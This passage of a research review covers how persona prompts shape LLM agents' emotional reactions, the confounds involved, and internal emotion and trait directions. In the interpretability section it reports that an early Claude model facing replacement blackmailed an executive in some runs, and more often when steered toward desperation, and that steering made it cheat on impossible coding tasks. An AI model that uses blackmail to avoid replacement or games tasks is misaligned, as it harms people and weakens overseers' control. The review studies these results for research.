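Human reviewers nevertheless preferred GPT-5.1's trait-based explanations. Five reviewers compared three explanations for a person's reaction: one that ignored personality, one based on the Myers–Briggs type and one based on the Big Five. They chose the Big Five explanation as most consistent with the persona 79 percent of the time and as most plausible 70 percent of the time.

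The first result is unsurprising, because an explanation written without information about the person can hardly refer to their personality. More importantly, the model didn't have to predict the reaction, because the prompt included the emotion the person had reported and its strength. If someone reports fear after reading about a fire, the model can point to their neuroticism, and if they report no emotion, it can point to their self-discipline. A model could therefore explain either reaction convincingly without being able to predict which would occur.

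### Calculating the reaction from the traits

Instead of leaving the model to work out how traits affect emotion, a simulation can specify the relationship. Marigliano and colleagues, whose simulated Americans and Canadians reacted to news events, calculated eight baseline emotions for each persona:

baseline emotions = W × trait scores,

where W is a table of weights linking the Big Five to the emotions. The strongest weights, 0.6, connect neuroticism with negative emotions. Links such as extraversion with joy have weights of 0.4, and weaker ones have 0.3. The researchers took the directions of these links from personality research.

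The simulation then changes anger, disgust, sadness and fear by −0.25 × salience × stance. Joy, trust and anticipation change by the same amount in the opposite direction. Surprise depends on salience but not on stance.

Here is an example for fear, with invented inputs and the assumption that only neuroticism affects its baseline. One persona has a neuroticism score of 0.8 and another has 0.3, so their baseline fear is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Both oppose an event, with a stance of −0.8 and a salience of 0.9. The event changes their fear by

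−0.25 × 0.9 × (−0.8) = +0.18.

The results are 0.66 and 0.36. The gap between the personas is 0.30 before and after the event, because the factor of 0.25 is the same for everyone. Two personas can still react differently if their stances differ, but a persona's stance comes from its country and community plus some random variation, not from its traits. Emotion values must also stay between 0 and 1, which can change the gap near those limits.

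Neurotic people seem to differ in reactivity as well as in baseline, so a developer could make the factor larger for personas with higher neuroticism, preferably using estimates from human data.

Because the fullest prompt included cues about the calculated emotions, the model didn't have to infer them from the traits. To measure how well the replies fitted the persona, Marigliano and colleagues used

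persona consistency = 1 − the average difference between expressed and baseline emotions.

This score rose from 0.363 with demographics alone to 0.580 with the fullest prompt. The researchers acknowledge that it compares the replies with emotions they had assigned, not with those of real people. It also penalises replies that match the emotion the simulation calculated. In the example, a reply that expressed exactly the calculated fear of 0.66 would lose points because the baseline was 0.48.

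The score may also have risen because the replies became more emotional overall. Their average emotional intensity more than tripled, which would bring them closer to the assigned levels if the earlier replies were too flat. The trait scores seem to have contributed little, since adding them to a prompt that already had baseline emotions and moral values raised consistency only from 0.485 to 0.514.

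### Comparison with Facebook users

Marigliano and colleagues also compared their personas' reactions with Facebook users' reactions to posts about the same events. Some demographic patterns matched. For the *Roe v. Wade* decision, anger in both groups declined with age and was stronger on the political left. For the launch of a US suicide hotline, sadness increased with age in both groups.

Other patterns differed between Facebook users and the personas. Right-leaning Facebook users responded to the *Roe* decision with more "Haha" reactions and less anger than left-leaning users, whereas right-leaning personas mostly just expressed less emotion. Facebook users chose "Sorry" far more than any other reaction, while the personas' emotions were more varied. In a separate comparison about COVID-19 vaccines, the political divide was much larger among Facebook users than among the personas.

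The personas also expressed too little anger. With the fullest prompt, their anger about *Roe* fell despite the formula, while average fear rose from 0.060 to 0.457 and sadness from 0.100 to 0.566. GPT-4o mini may tend to avoid writing angry text even when the prompt calls for it. The shortfall can't be measured exactly because Facebook's reaction buttons don't correspond directly to the simulation's eight emotions.

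The Facebook data breaks reactions down by age, gender and politics, but not by personality. Researchers can use it to test whether older personas are less angry, as older users are, but not whether neurotic personas react like neurotic people.

### Agents matched to people one by one

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) matched each agent to a real person, which let them compare traits directly. In their game, one player divides 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points can accept the division or spend between 0 and 9 points to wipe out the first player's earnings. The observer rates their own valence and arousal from −100 to 100 after seeing the division and again after the decision.

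In the main experiment, 1,017 people played 60 rounds as the observer. For each of four models, the researchers created 1,017 agents with the same profiles as these people. Each profile listed the person's age, gender and scores for sensitivity to injustice, emotional reactivity, concern for others' payoffs, depressive symptoms and autistic traits.

The agents reported stronger emotions than the people they were modelled on. After an unfair division, their valence was lower than people's by 19 points for DeepSeek-V3, 26 for o3-mini, 40 for GPT-3.5 and 48 for DeepSeek-R1. The agents' punishment jumped when the division changed from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high as the division became more unfair. People punished more as the unfairness grew and less as the cost of punishing rose, but the cost had less effect on the agents. The instructions said that any division other than 15–15 was not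 absolutely fair, which the models may have taken more literally than people did.

Emotion and punishment were also more strongly correlated in most of the agents than in people. Among unfair divisions, the correlation between valence and punishment, after adjusting for cost, was −0.19 for people and −0.73 for o3-mini. A negative correlation means that unhappier observers punished more. Only GPT-3.5 had a weaker correlation than people, at −0.10.

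Having to report their emotions made both people and agents punish more, and the increase was larger for three of the four models than for people. A fair comparison therefore needs people and agents to report their emotions at the same points, as they did in the main experiment.

Liu and colleagues also tested agents without personas, and found that agents with personas had patterns of emotion and behaviour closer to people's. They take this as support for persona prompts, but the benefit might come from answering as a human rather than as an AI system, whatever the persona's traits. If agents with randomly swapped profiles did just as well, the particular traits would not be responsible.

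The effects of traits matched less closely. Each characteristic affected the agents more than it affected people, both in the emotions they reported and in how often they punished. For instance, a profile that mentions high sensitivity to injustice seems to have affected an agent's reactions more than the trait affected a real person's. Newer models may exaggerate these effects less, because all four models are old by now and the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people overall than the other two.

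### Profiles that determine too much

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found a similar exaggeration in attitudes. They built personas from the profiles of 14,000 people in the European Social Survey, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions that the same people had answered.

The profiles explained 19.2 percent of the variation in people's answers. In the models' answers, the profiles produced variation equal to 61.7 percent of the total variation in people's answers for Gemini and 46.8 percent for GPT-5-mini, or about three times and two and a half times as much as the profiles explained in people. Yet the models' answers correlated at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini with those of the people they represented.

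Some of that shortfall is unavoidable because people with the same profile give different answers. Even predicting the average answer for each profile would give a correlation of only about 0.44 with individuals' answers. The models fell well short of that too, so they must have got some differences between profiles wrong as well as exaggerating them.

One reason may be that the models relied too heavily on a few details. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about seven tenths in GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third in people's. The detail closest in meaning to the question tended to influence the answer most. An agent with an emotional persona might similarly react to an alarming post based mostly on the word "anxious" in its profile and neglect the rest.

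Running the same persona repeatedly restores little of the missing variety. In Suchecki and Florès' test, the variation between runs was only 12 percent as large as the variation in people's answers that the profiles left unexplained. If emotional reactions follow the same pattern, a simulated population will exaggerate the difference between anxious and calm people and understate how much anxious people differ from one another.

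## Confounds and the controls that expose them

Agents with different personas often differ in other ways too, and any of these confounds can look like a persona effect. Other confounds look like an effect of the situation, or hide a real effect. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help, because the new replies have the same confound. The investigator needs a comparison in which the confound and the persona would produce different results.

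### The base model

In logs like Moltbook's, cheerful profiles may go with cheerful replies only because the owners who wrote those profiles also chose base models that tend to produce cheerful text. If so, the relationship fades among agents that share a base model. Running every persona on every base model removes this confound.

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, did this in a simulated social network. They copied personas from real Moltbook agents and rotated base models among the personas from run to run, with two, three or four models in each network. They measured the number of comments an agent received per post, not emotion. The table gives the share of variation in comments per post that each factor explained.

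| Base models in the network | Persona | Agent's own base model | Own base model and the others present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 8.6% | 10.2% | 27.8% |
| Three | 7.0% | 15.6% | 26.7% |
| Four | 5.6% | 31.7% | 31.7% |

Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that base models matter more as networks become more mixed. The last column suggests that the experimental design accounts for part of the increase. Results for two-model networks depended heavily on which two models they paired, whereas all the four-model networks in this analysis contained the same four. The share hardly rises after controlling for the other models in the network.

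The base model still explained more than the persona in every row. On held-out data, persona explained about 7, 3 and −7 percent of the variation. A negative figure means the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

The choice of outcome can create a confound. In two-model networks, persona seemed to matter more than the base model for total comments received, but only because some personas posted more. Similarly, a talkative persona will produce more fearful comments in total than a quiet one, even if each comment is no more fearful. The average per comment is a better measure of reaction.

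The choice of base model could easily distort emotion scores too. Roytburg and Ippolito used word patterns alone to identify which of five base models had written a text, and were right 92 percent of the time. They identified the persona correctly 33 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent by chance. Typical phrases included "resonates deeply" for GLM-4 and "stop trying" for Gemma 4. An emotion classifier might score the first as warm and the second as irritated, whatever the persona.

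### Agents choose what they answer

On a social network, agents choose which posts to answer, and this alone can create an apparent persona effect. For example, two hypothetical agents might each score 7 out of 10 for fear when answering an alarming post and 2 when answering an ordinary one. If they differ only in the posts they choose, the agent that answers a larger share of alarming posts will have a higher average fear score.

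| Agent | Alarming posts answered | Ordinary posts answered | Average fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous profile | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Calm profile | 2 | 8 | 3 |

The nervous agent seems twice as fearful overall, but the gap disappears when we compare the agents on alarming posts and ordinary posts separately. With real logs, this correction is incomplete because the nervous agent may also pick the most frightening of the alarming posts. The investigator can remove the problem entirely by assigning posts to the agents.

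The persona may have influenced the choice of posts, so someone estimating how much fear an agent will add to a site should include the three-point gap, even though it doesn't measure reactivity.

The base model also influences which posts agents comment on. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulation, agents running on gpt-oss-20b commented on one another's posts 44 percent more than random choice would predict, and on posts by Magistral agents 34 percent less. The prompt also told agents to pick posts that fitted their own angle, which would tend to make the posts they responded to depend on their persona.

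Shared circumstances can similarly be mistaken for a context effect. In Durupinar's simulated evacuations, agents with alarmed neighbours tended to become slightly more upset at the next step, as if emotion were spreading between them. The relationship disappeared when Durupinar compared moments within the same run and allowed for the general trend over time. Some runs were probably more alarming for everyone, so neighbours were upset together without necessarily upsetting one another. In a calm plaza, the relationship remained after the same check. A more direct test is to prevent agents from perceiving one another, as Durupinar did in another scenario.

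### One wording for each persona

If an experiment uses one description of an anxious character and one of a calm character, the difference in their replies includes the effects of any quirks in the wording. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details matter in personality questionnaires. They gave 13 small models five personas and wrote five versions each of every persona's description, the instructions, the questions and the answer symbols (such as 1–5 or A–E). Using every combination gave 3,125 prompts for each question.

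One study tested how much a model's answers differed between prompts that were supposed to be equivalent. For each pair of prompts, it compared the probabilities the model gave to the five possible answers and calculated the smallest average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If one prompt always produced a 3 and another always produced a 4, the distance would be 1. On the Big Five questionnaire, the average distance was 0.50 to 1.05, depending on the model.

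For many questions, the four details together explained more variation than persona did. This comparison favors the details because it sets four factors combined against one. If all five had equal influence, the details would account for 80 percent of the explained variation. The personas also came from a general collection of character sketches and weren't designed to differ on the Big Five. Larger models may be less sensitive to the details.

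The instructions and answer symbols usually mattered most, and rewording the persona mattered least. But much of the effect of the instructions and symbols cancels out when an experiment uses the same ones for every persona. The persona text has to differ between characters, so each persona needs several paraphrases.

Suppose that wording quirks shift a persona's average fear score by about one point in either direction (a standard deviation of 1). With k paraphrases per persona, wording alone then gives the gap between two personas a standard deviation of

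√(2 / k).

This is 1.4 points with one wording per persona and 0.6 with five. Collecting a thousand more replies to the same two descriptions leaves it at 1.4.

Paraphrases of a persona need checking because they can change the character. One of Schwager and colleagues' personas "sometimes procrastinate[s] on financial reviews". A supposedly equivalent version has her facing financial struggles and "the heavy weight of economic pressure", which could easily change how she reacts to news of layoffs.

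The choice of model to write the paraphrases also matters. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), two language models rewrote consumer complaints in the styles of 36 kinds of people, who differed in features such as age and education. Both models were told to keep every fact. A third model then estimated the probability that each complaint deserved compensation. The choice of rewriting model explained 47 percent of the variation in these estimates between versions of the same complaint, while the kind of person explained 1.6 percent, counting only effects that appeared with both rewriters.

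These personas belonged to the people complaining, not to the agent that judged them, and the outcome wasn't emotional. The result is still a good reason to have several writers each paraphrase every persona. Researchers should also check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning. When Priest had two other models look for important factual changes in the rewrites, one flagged 3.3 percent and the other 11.7 percent, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance.

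### Scores that measure something else

An emotion classifier may detect fear in an agent's reply when the agent is only repeating words from a post or from its own profile. If a calm agent replies, "You wrote that you're terrified and nobody is safe. Change your password," the fear is in the quotation, but the agent may seem to have caught it from the post. Similarly, "As a naturally anxious agent, I suggest a new password" may score as fearful because it repeats the agent's profile.

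The investigator can delete any text in the replies that was copied from the post or profile, then score the replies again. If the effect shrinks sharply, copying explains much of it. Deletion won't remove a paraphrase such as "I can see this frightened you", so human raters should score a sample of replies for the commenter's own emotion. They shouldn't see the profile, since knowing that an agent is supposed to be nervous might lead them to find nervousness in its reply.

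Using the same model to write and to judge creates another problem. In Priest's study, each of two GPT models decided only the complaints it had rewritten, so, as Priest points out, comparing them mixes differences in judgement with differences in writing. In an emotion study, every judge should score replies from every base model. If a persona effect appears only when a model judges its own replies, the judge may be recognising its own way of portraying anxiety.

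Some agents also have a recorded emotional state, which may not match what they write. In *Emotional Plants*, Vekić, Salah and Akdag (2026) gave potted plants sensors and a language model to speak for them. The software kept a running score of each plant's pleasure, arousal and dominance. Across 3,443 responses, these scores agreed only moderately with the sentiment of the plants' messages. Two tools based on word lists rated the messages as much more positive than a trained classifier did.

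Vekić and colleagues interpret the mismatch as a gap between internal state and outward expression, but some mismatch was inevitable because of how their software calculated the state. It ran another emotion classifier on the plant's own messages and smoothed the results over time, so a new message moved the score at most halfway towards the emotion in that message. If a plant with a neutral score wrote something frightened, with a pleasure value of −0.64, its recorded pleasure would fall only to −0.32. An investigator should check how software produces a state before treating it as independent evidence.

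Text can also miss part of an emotion. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) compared people's ratings of their own emotions with estimates based on what they wrote. For arousal, the ratings correlated at only 0.24 with the language model's estimates and 0.02 with those from a word-based method. The word-based method's correlation was higher for valence, at 0.32. If agents' text has the same limitation, a persona that mainly changes arousal could appear to have no effect.

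### Comments that people wrote or directed

*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) notes that Moltbook doesn't verify agents, so researchers can't tell which accounts are autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. Hasan and Shahid, however, assumed that people couldn't post there. If a person writes both a gloomy profile and gloomy comments, the persona and reactions will match even though a language model wrote neither.

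*When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, traits and posting rules. Those files are part of the prompted persona, so this influence isn't a confound. A person does introduce a confound by writing a particular reply or telling the agent what to say in it.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for human involvement in the timing of posts. Agents normally wake on a schedule, so Li expected autonomous ones to post at regular intervals. The measure was

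coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval.

Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3 percent as autonomous (scores below 0.5), 54.8 percent as human-influenced (scores above 1), and the remaining 29.9 percent as unclear.

This test probably misclassifies many agents. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time will have a coefficient of about √(1 − p), so it must post on more than three quarters of its visits to count as autonomous. An outage can have a larger effect. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours during Li's study. If the calculation included the outage, an agent with 20 four-hour intervals and one 44-hour gap would score about 1.4 and count as human-influenced.

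Li treats the restart after the outage as the main validation, because irregular accounts returned first, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. But Li also attributes a high share of regular accounts after the restart to scheduled agents resuming before human operators did. The two explanations can't both hold for the same accounts and period.

Other estimates vary widely. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), Luo, Zhang and colleagues used two timing tests on agents whose owners they could identify. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) looked for coordinated "puppet" accounts, mostly by checking for rapid bursts of posts and duplicated text.

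| Source | Sign used | Accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Coefficient of variation above 1 | 54.8% of 9,838 |
| Luo and colleagues | Coefficient of variation above 1 | 20.1% of 10,659 |
| Luo and colleagues | At least three of four suspicious timing patterns | 8.8% of 10,659 |
| *Topological collapse* | Mostly bursts or duplicated text | 66.1% of 174,458 |

The first two rows use the same cut-off. Their results may differ because half of the agents in Luo and colleagues' study had posted no more than twice, which is too few posts to measure irregularity. The last row uses a different measure, three posts less than a second apart, which suggests a script rather than a person typing. None of these figures is reliable enough on its own to correct a study's results.

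A few accounts can also dominate the data. Li found that four accounts had written about 32 percent of the comments in the initial data, nearly all on one day. Averaging each agent's comments before comparing agents keeps these accounts from outweighing the rest.

Owners may influence agents even when they don't write the posts. Luo and colleagues compared agents' posts with their owners' Twitter posts. Measures of positive and negative tone correlated at 0.06 to 0.15, and the relationship persisted among agents with no biography. They found no clear relationship for fear or joy. Removing suspected human-operated accounts changed the results little overall. If owners also shape their agents' biographies, a small match between biography and tone could come from the owner's wider influence.

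An investigator working from logs can at best repeat the analysis under several definitions of a suspicious account and check whether the result holds. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) narrows the analysis to three agents whose timing appears to rule out a human operator, but timing doesn't show who directed a particular post. Investigators can avoid this problem by running the agents themselves.

### Replies that are missing

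Missing replies bias the results when the chance of losing one depends on both the persona and the emotion in the reply. In Durupinar's test of a small Llama model, for example, the neurotic persona produced far more unusable responses than the stable one.

Suppose a calm persona and a nervous persona are equally fearful. Half of each persona's replies score 4 for fear and half score 8, so both average 6. The calm persona always uses the required format, but the nervous persona breaks it in three quarters of the replies that would score 8. If badly formatted replies are discarded, 100 attempts by the nervous persona leave 50 replies that score 4 and about 12 that score 8. The nervous persona's average falls to 4.8, so it appears less fearful than the calm persona, which still averages 6.

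Comparing failure rates between personas shows whether missing scores could bias the results, but not by how much. The investigator can estimate the range of possible bias by filling in the missing scores first with the lowest possible value and then with the highest. On a scale from 0 to 10, the nervous persona's true average could be anywhere from 3.0 to 6.75, which includes the calm persona's average of 6. The data therefore can't show which persona was more fearful. A better solution is to let the agent answer in ordinary text and have separate software extract the scores.

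Sometimes the loss is less visible. Schwager and colleagues found that most models assigned 10 to 15 percent of their probability to text that wasn't a permitted answer. The researchers dropped that text and rescaled the remaining probabilities to total 100 percent. This is reasonable if the lost answers resemble the others, but not if an anxious persona often responds to a distressing question by refusing to choose.

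Log studies also lose agents over time. Of 629 accounts that Li first classed as autonomous, 75 percent never posted again during the study. A comparison of early and late reactions could therefore appear to show a change in mood when only the set of agents had changed. Following the same agents throughout would avoid this, although those that stay may not be typical. Studies of comments can also miss reactions, because not replying can be one. If a calm agent ignores most alarms, such a study will include only the few that prompted a reply.

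### A compact protocol

An experiment can guard against most of these confounds at once:

1. **Write several versions.** Give each persona at least five wordings from the same set of writers, and have people check that the meaning stays the same. Add a condition with no persona but otherwise identical instructions.
2. **Choose the stimuli in advance.** Include neutral posts, to measure the baseline, and several kinds of emotional post. Set some of each aside for the final test.
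3. **Cross everything.** Show every post to every version of every persona on at least three base models, and collect several replies each time. Four personas with five wordings each, plus the no-persona condition, make 21 prompts. With 40 posts, three base models and five replies per combination, the experiment produces 12,600 replies.
4. **Use fresh sessions.** Start each reply with the same memory and no earlier conversation. Leave out personality questionnaires, which can prime the agent.
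5. **Keep every attempt.** Record refusals, formatting errors and silence, and compare their rates between personas.
6. **Score without labels.** Remove copied text, hide the personas from the raters, and use judges from more than one model family. Have people score a sample.
7. **Include a persona that should work.** One that explicitly panics at any sign of danger should raise the fear score. If it doesn't, a null result for subtler personas means little. Priest ran a similar check and found that all three systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to relevant facts than to writing style.
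8. **Shuffle the persona labels.** Estimate baseline and reactivity separately for each base model, then repeat the analysis with the labels reassigned at random. Keep all the replies to one wording together. Ten wordings can form two groups of five in 252 ways, so a real difference can stand out clearly. Six wordings can form two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in 20.
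9. **Test once on the posts set aside.** Fix the analysis first. Priest explored 2,000 complaints, then ran the main tests once on 1,000 new ones. A persona effect that appears only on the original posts may depend on their particular wording.

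## Evidence from the model's internal representations

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns what agents write, report or do. Anyone with access to a model's internal activity could look for a representation of the persona before an emotional stimulus and a representation of the emotion after it. Researchers have found both, but no published study seems to have tested whether the persona representation predicts the emotion representation.

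### Finding a direction and using it

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. To find how a model represents fear, researchers run many fearful texts and other texts through it and average the activations for each group. They then subtract the average for the other texts from the average for the fearful texts, which gives a direction, v, that points towards "fearful".

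They can then score any new text by projection, which measures how far its activations, a, lie along that direction:

score = (a · v) / |v|

Suppose a model had only two activations. If fearful texts averaged (5, 3) and other texts averaged (2, −1), the direction would be the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. A new text at (1, 1) would score (1 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.4, and one at (4, 2) would score 4.

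A high score shows only that the direction is correlated with fear. Researchers test whether it affects behaviour by steering, which means adding some of the direction to the activations while the model writes. Adding two units of the direction to the text at (1, 1) would raise its score to 3.4. If the model then acts more fearfully, the direction has a causal effect. Random directions make a good control, because any large enough disturbance can change what a model writes.

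### Directions for emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns common in unemotional conversations.

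The directions responded to emotional situations even when the text named no emotion. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking a painkiller and asked for help getting more. Increasing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the "terrified" score, although the user sounded just as happy.

That test matters because vocabulary alone can explain some of the other evidence. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used only static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every context, to identify the emotion in stories that never named it. Such vectors can hardly explain a reaction to a single changed digit.

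The main axis of variation among Claude's emotion directions correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of valence. With the same method, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two small models that anyone can download.

Steering changed Claude's decisions as well as its tone. In one scenario, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant that faced replacement and discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72 percent, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. In impossible programming tasks, steering towards "desperate" made Claude cheat more, sometimes without any visible emotion in its text. A study that scores only the wording of replies could therefore miss an emotion representation that affects what the agent does.

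### Whose emotion, and for how long?

The directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues used eight prompts to compare scores at the end of a user's message with scores just before Claude's reply. The later scores correlated more strongly with the emotion scores of the reply itself (0.87 compared with 0.59). Investigators should therefore measure the agent's reaction just before or during the reply, because a reading taken on the post mainly measures the stimulus.

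The "loving" score rose before the reply in all eight cases, whether the user was excited, angry or bored. This consistency suggests that the rise is part of Claude's default character. Repeating the test with other prompted personas would show whether it comes from that character or from the base model.

Claude also has separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. The two sets are nearly perpendicular, so a high score on one implies almost nothing about the other. Measuring both could help interpret the Moltbook logs, where a caring reply to a frightened author looks like a failure to react. Such a reply should score high for the other speaker's fear and low for the agent's own. The same directions work for any two people in a dialogue, however, so they are not specific to the Assistant or the user.

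Sofroniew and colleagues found no convincing sign of a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character had, including in dialogues where the character hid the emotion or discussed an unrelated topic. The classifier was right 76 percent of the time for hidden emotions and 39 percent for unrelated topics; chance accuracy was 7 percent. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content. They suspected it had learned quirks of its training data.

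A lasting state might still exist in a form their methods can't detect. But the model may not need one, because it can look back at earlier text whenever that text becomes relevant. An agent with a nervous persona might therefore show no unusual fear during small talk and still react strongly to an alarm.

Upsetting news from earlier in the conversation could influence the reply through the same mechanism, so a high fear score after the alarm can't show whether the persona or the news caused it. The investigator still has to vary the persona and the earlier events separately.

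Sofroniew and colleagues compared the finished Claude with an earlier version trained only to predict text. The further training had raised scores for emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered them for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on emotionally challenging prompts, so training shifted much the same emotions in both cases, though somewhat more on the challenging prompts. This suggests that the further training mainly moved the default character's baseline and slightly changed its reactivity.

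### Emotion or situation?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that these directions may represent situations rather than emotions. People use desperate language to describe being trapped, so a direction for "an agent with few options left" would look like one for desperation. As evidence, Peiris cites Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose "desperate" score rose while the model was failing at a task and fell once it found a way forward, even an illegitimate one.

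Peiris also points out that steering towards desperation increased cheating without making Claude sound desperate. This is weaker evidence, since people can act out of desperation and stay composed. In a more telling result from the same report, steering towards either "paranoid", an emotion, or "perfectionist", a character trait, made the model stop and think before a destructive action. If both directions simply evoke a situation that calls for care, an investigator could mistake one for the other.

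The dispute matters for explaining a persona effect, though it may not matter for predicting what an agent will do. If a nervous persona raises the fear score, the model may be treating the same danger as more frightening, or it may have inferred that the danger is greater.

### Directions for character

Researchers can find a direction for a character trait in the same way. Anthropic's persona vectors, introduced in 2025, start from a plain description of a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the vector is the difference between the average activations of two contrasting groups of responses. Developers can use the vector to monitor, strengthen or suppress the trait. Researchers later made such vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait.

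The quality of a persona direction depends on the examples contrasted to compute it. If the anxious examples are about fires and the calm ones about gardens, the direction will partly represent fire. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) avoids this by using high-trait and low-trait reactions to the same situation, with 500 pairs for each Big Five trait. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to find features that distinguish the high-trait reactions from the low-trait ones.

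Zhang and colleagues' neuroticism feature was active in 322 of the 500 neurotic reactions and 48 of the stable ones. After they reworded the examples, the figures were 252 and 101, so the gap shrank from 274 to 151. The gap for conscientiousness hardly changed, from 316 to 329. They conclude that the features capture meaning rather than wording, but that seems only partly true for neuroticism.

Another drawback of their method is that a direction built from neurotic reactions to bad news already includes some of the emotion it is supposed to predict, because those reactions are likely to contain fear or distress.

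### Persona neurons that vary with the topic

In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) studied individual neurons instead of directions. They prompted models to show the high or low end of a Big Five trait while answering questions on 30 topics. They counted a neuron as a persona neuron for a topic if its activation rate differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two prompts.

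The set of persona neurons varied with the topic. When Wei and colleagues mapped the activity of these neurons, the largest distance between two topics within one trait was comparable to the distance between different traits. In one layer, the share of persona neurons differed by up to 2.23 percent between topics. The variation isn't just noise, because similar topics tended to lie close together.

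The comparison of distances may overstate the importance of the situation, because Wei and colleagues used the most distant of the 435 pairs formed by thirty topics, while five traits form only ten pairs. In another analysis, answers on four topics formed distinct clusters, but the method they used selects the view of the data that best separates the labelled groups.

Their steering experiments suggest that much of a trait's representation is shared between topics. Matching the neurons to the topic gave an average personality score of 9.59 out of 10 on one test, compared with 9.43 for a similar method that didn't match them. For neuroticism, the scores were 9.94 and 9.92. All of these scores are close to the maximum, so the real difference may be larger.

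The topic also affected how strongly the model expressed the steered traits. Neuroticism was weakest on questions about history and nostalgia, 1.64 standard deviations below its average. But that test had only 90 questions per trait, or about three per topic.

The study gives a reason to check whether a persona direction found in small talk still works in an emergency. It doesn't show that persona neurons change when an agent becomes frightened, because its topics, such as music and ethics, are not emotional stimuli.

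### Emotional conversations and the default character

*The Assistant Axis* tested whether emotional conversations move a model away from its default character. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, such as ghost and consultant. They then subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average for the default Assistant. A high score on the resulting axis means the model is representing a character close to its usual Assistant.

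Another language model then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Scores stayed in the Assistant's usual range when the subject was coding or writing. They fell much further when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a user who expressed suicidal thoughts.

The emotional context changed a persona measure, but it may not have caused a lasting change in the persona. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next score, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the score had moved since the previous reply. Consecutive messages are usually alike, so one message would explain little of the change even if it largely determined the score. In another conversation, practical questions brought a model that had been playing a criminal back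 into the Assistant's range.

A low score also doesn't show which character has replaced the Assistant. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. So a model that moves along this axis while talking to a distressed user has not necessarily become more neurotic.

### A test that combines both kinds of direction

To see whether a persona's internal trace predicts an emotional reaction, an investigator could proceed as follows:

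1. **Build the persona direction from unemotional text.** The same model answers the same everyday questions under neurotic and stable personas. Leaving emotional replies out reduces the risk of building fear into the measure.
2. **Build the fear direction separately.** Stories by many different characters would do, with no reference to the test personas.
3. **Read the persona before the stimulus.** In a fresh session, each of a few dozen personas answers the same neutral message. Using one message for all of them matters because the latest message has such a strong effect on the reading.
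4. **Read fear after the stimulus.** The investigator shows each persona an alarming post in one copy of the session and a neutral post in another. The fear reading comes just before the reply.
5. **Predict the difference.** If P is the persona reading, the model for persona p and post s is

fear after alarming post − fear after neutral post = aₛ + bPₚ + error.

Here aₛ is the average reaction to the post, and b shows whether personas with higher readings react more strongly. A separate analysis would show whether the persona reading predicts baseline fear, measured after the neutral post.

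The investigator should choose the layers and directions using some of the posts and personas, then test the prediction on the rest. The average reaction to a new post is unknown, but the investigator can still check whether personas with higher readings show larger rises in fear on that post. The investigator should also compare the readings with the trait levels written in the prompts, because the internal measure adds nothing to the prediction if the prompts predict the reactions just as well.

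Steering the model along the persona direction, with the prompt unchanged, would then test whether the persona causes the emotional reactions. Overlap between the persona and emotion directions complicates this test. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) found cosine similarities of about 0.40 between extraversion and joy and about 0.20 between neuroticism and anger in a semantic space for text, where 0 means two directions are perpendicular and 1 means they are the same. At a similarity of 0.20, pushing a model five units along the first direction automatically adds one unit to its score on the second.

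That automatic rise is the same after neutral and alarming posts, so it cancels out of the difference between them, at least at the layer where the investigator adds the push. It may not cancel out in later layers. It is safer to remove the shared part from the persona direction first and see whether the effect remains.

The Big Five directions may also overlap with one another. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) raises the possibility that they are mostly one shared structure with small deviations. The investigator should therefore check whether the other four traits predict fear equally well.

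### The nearest existing studies

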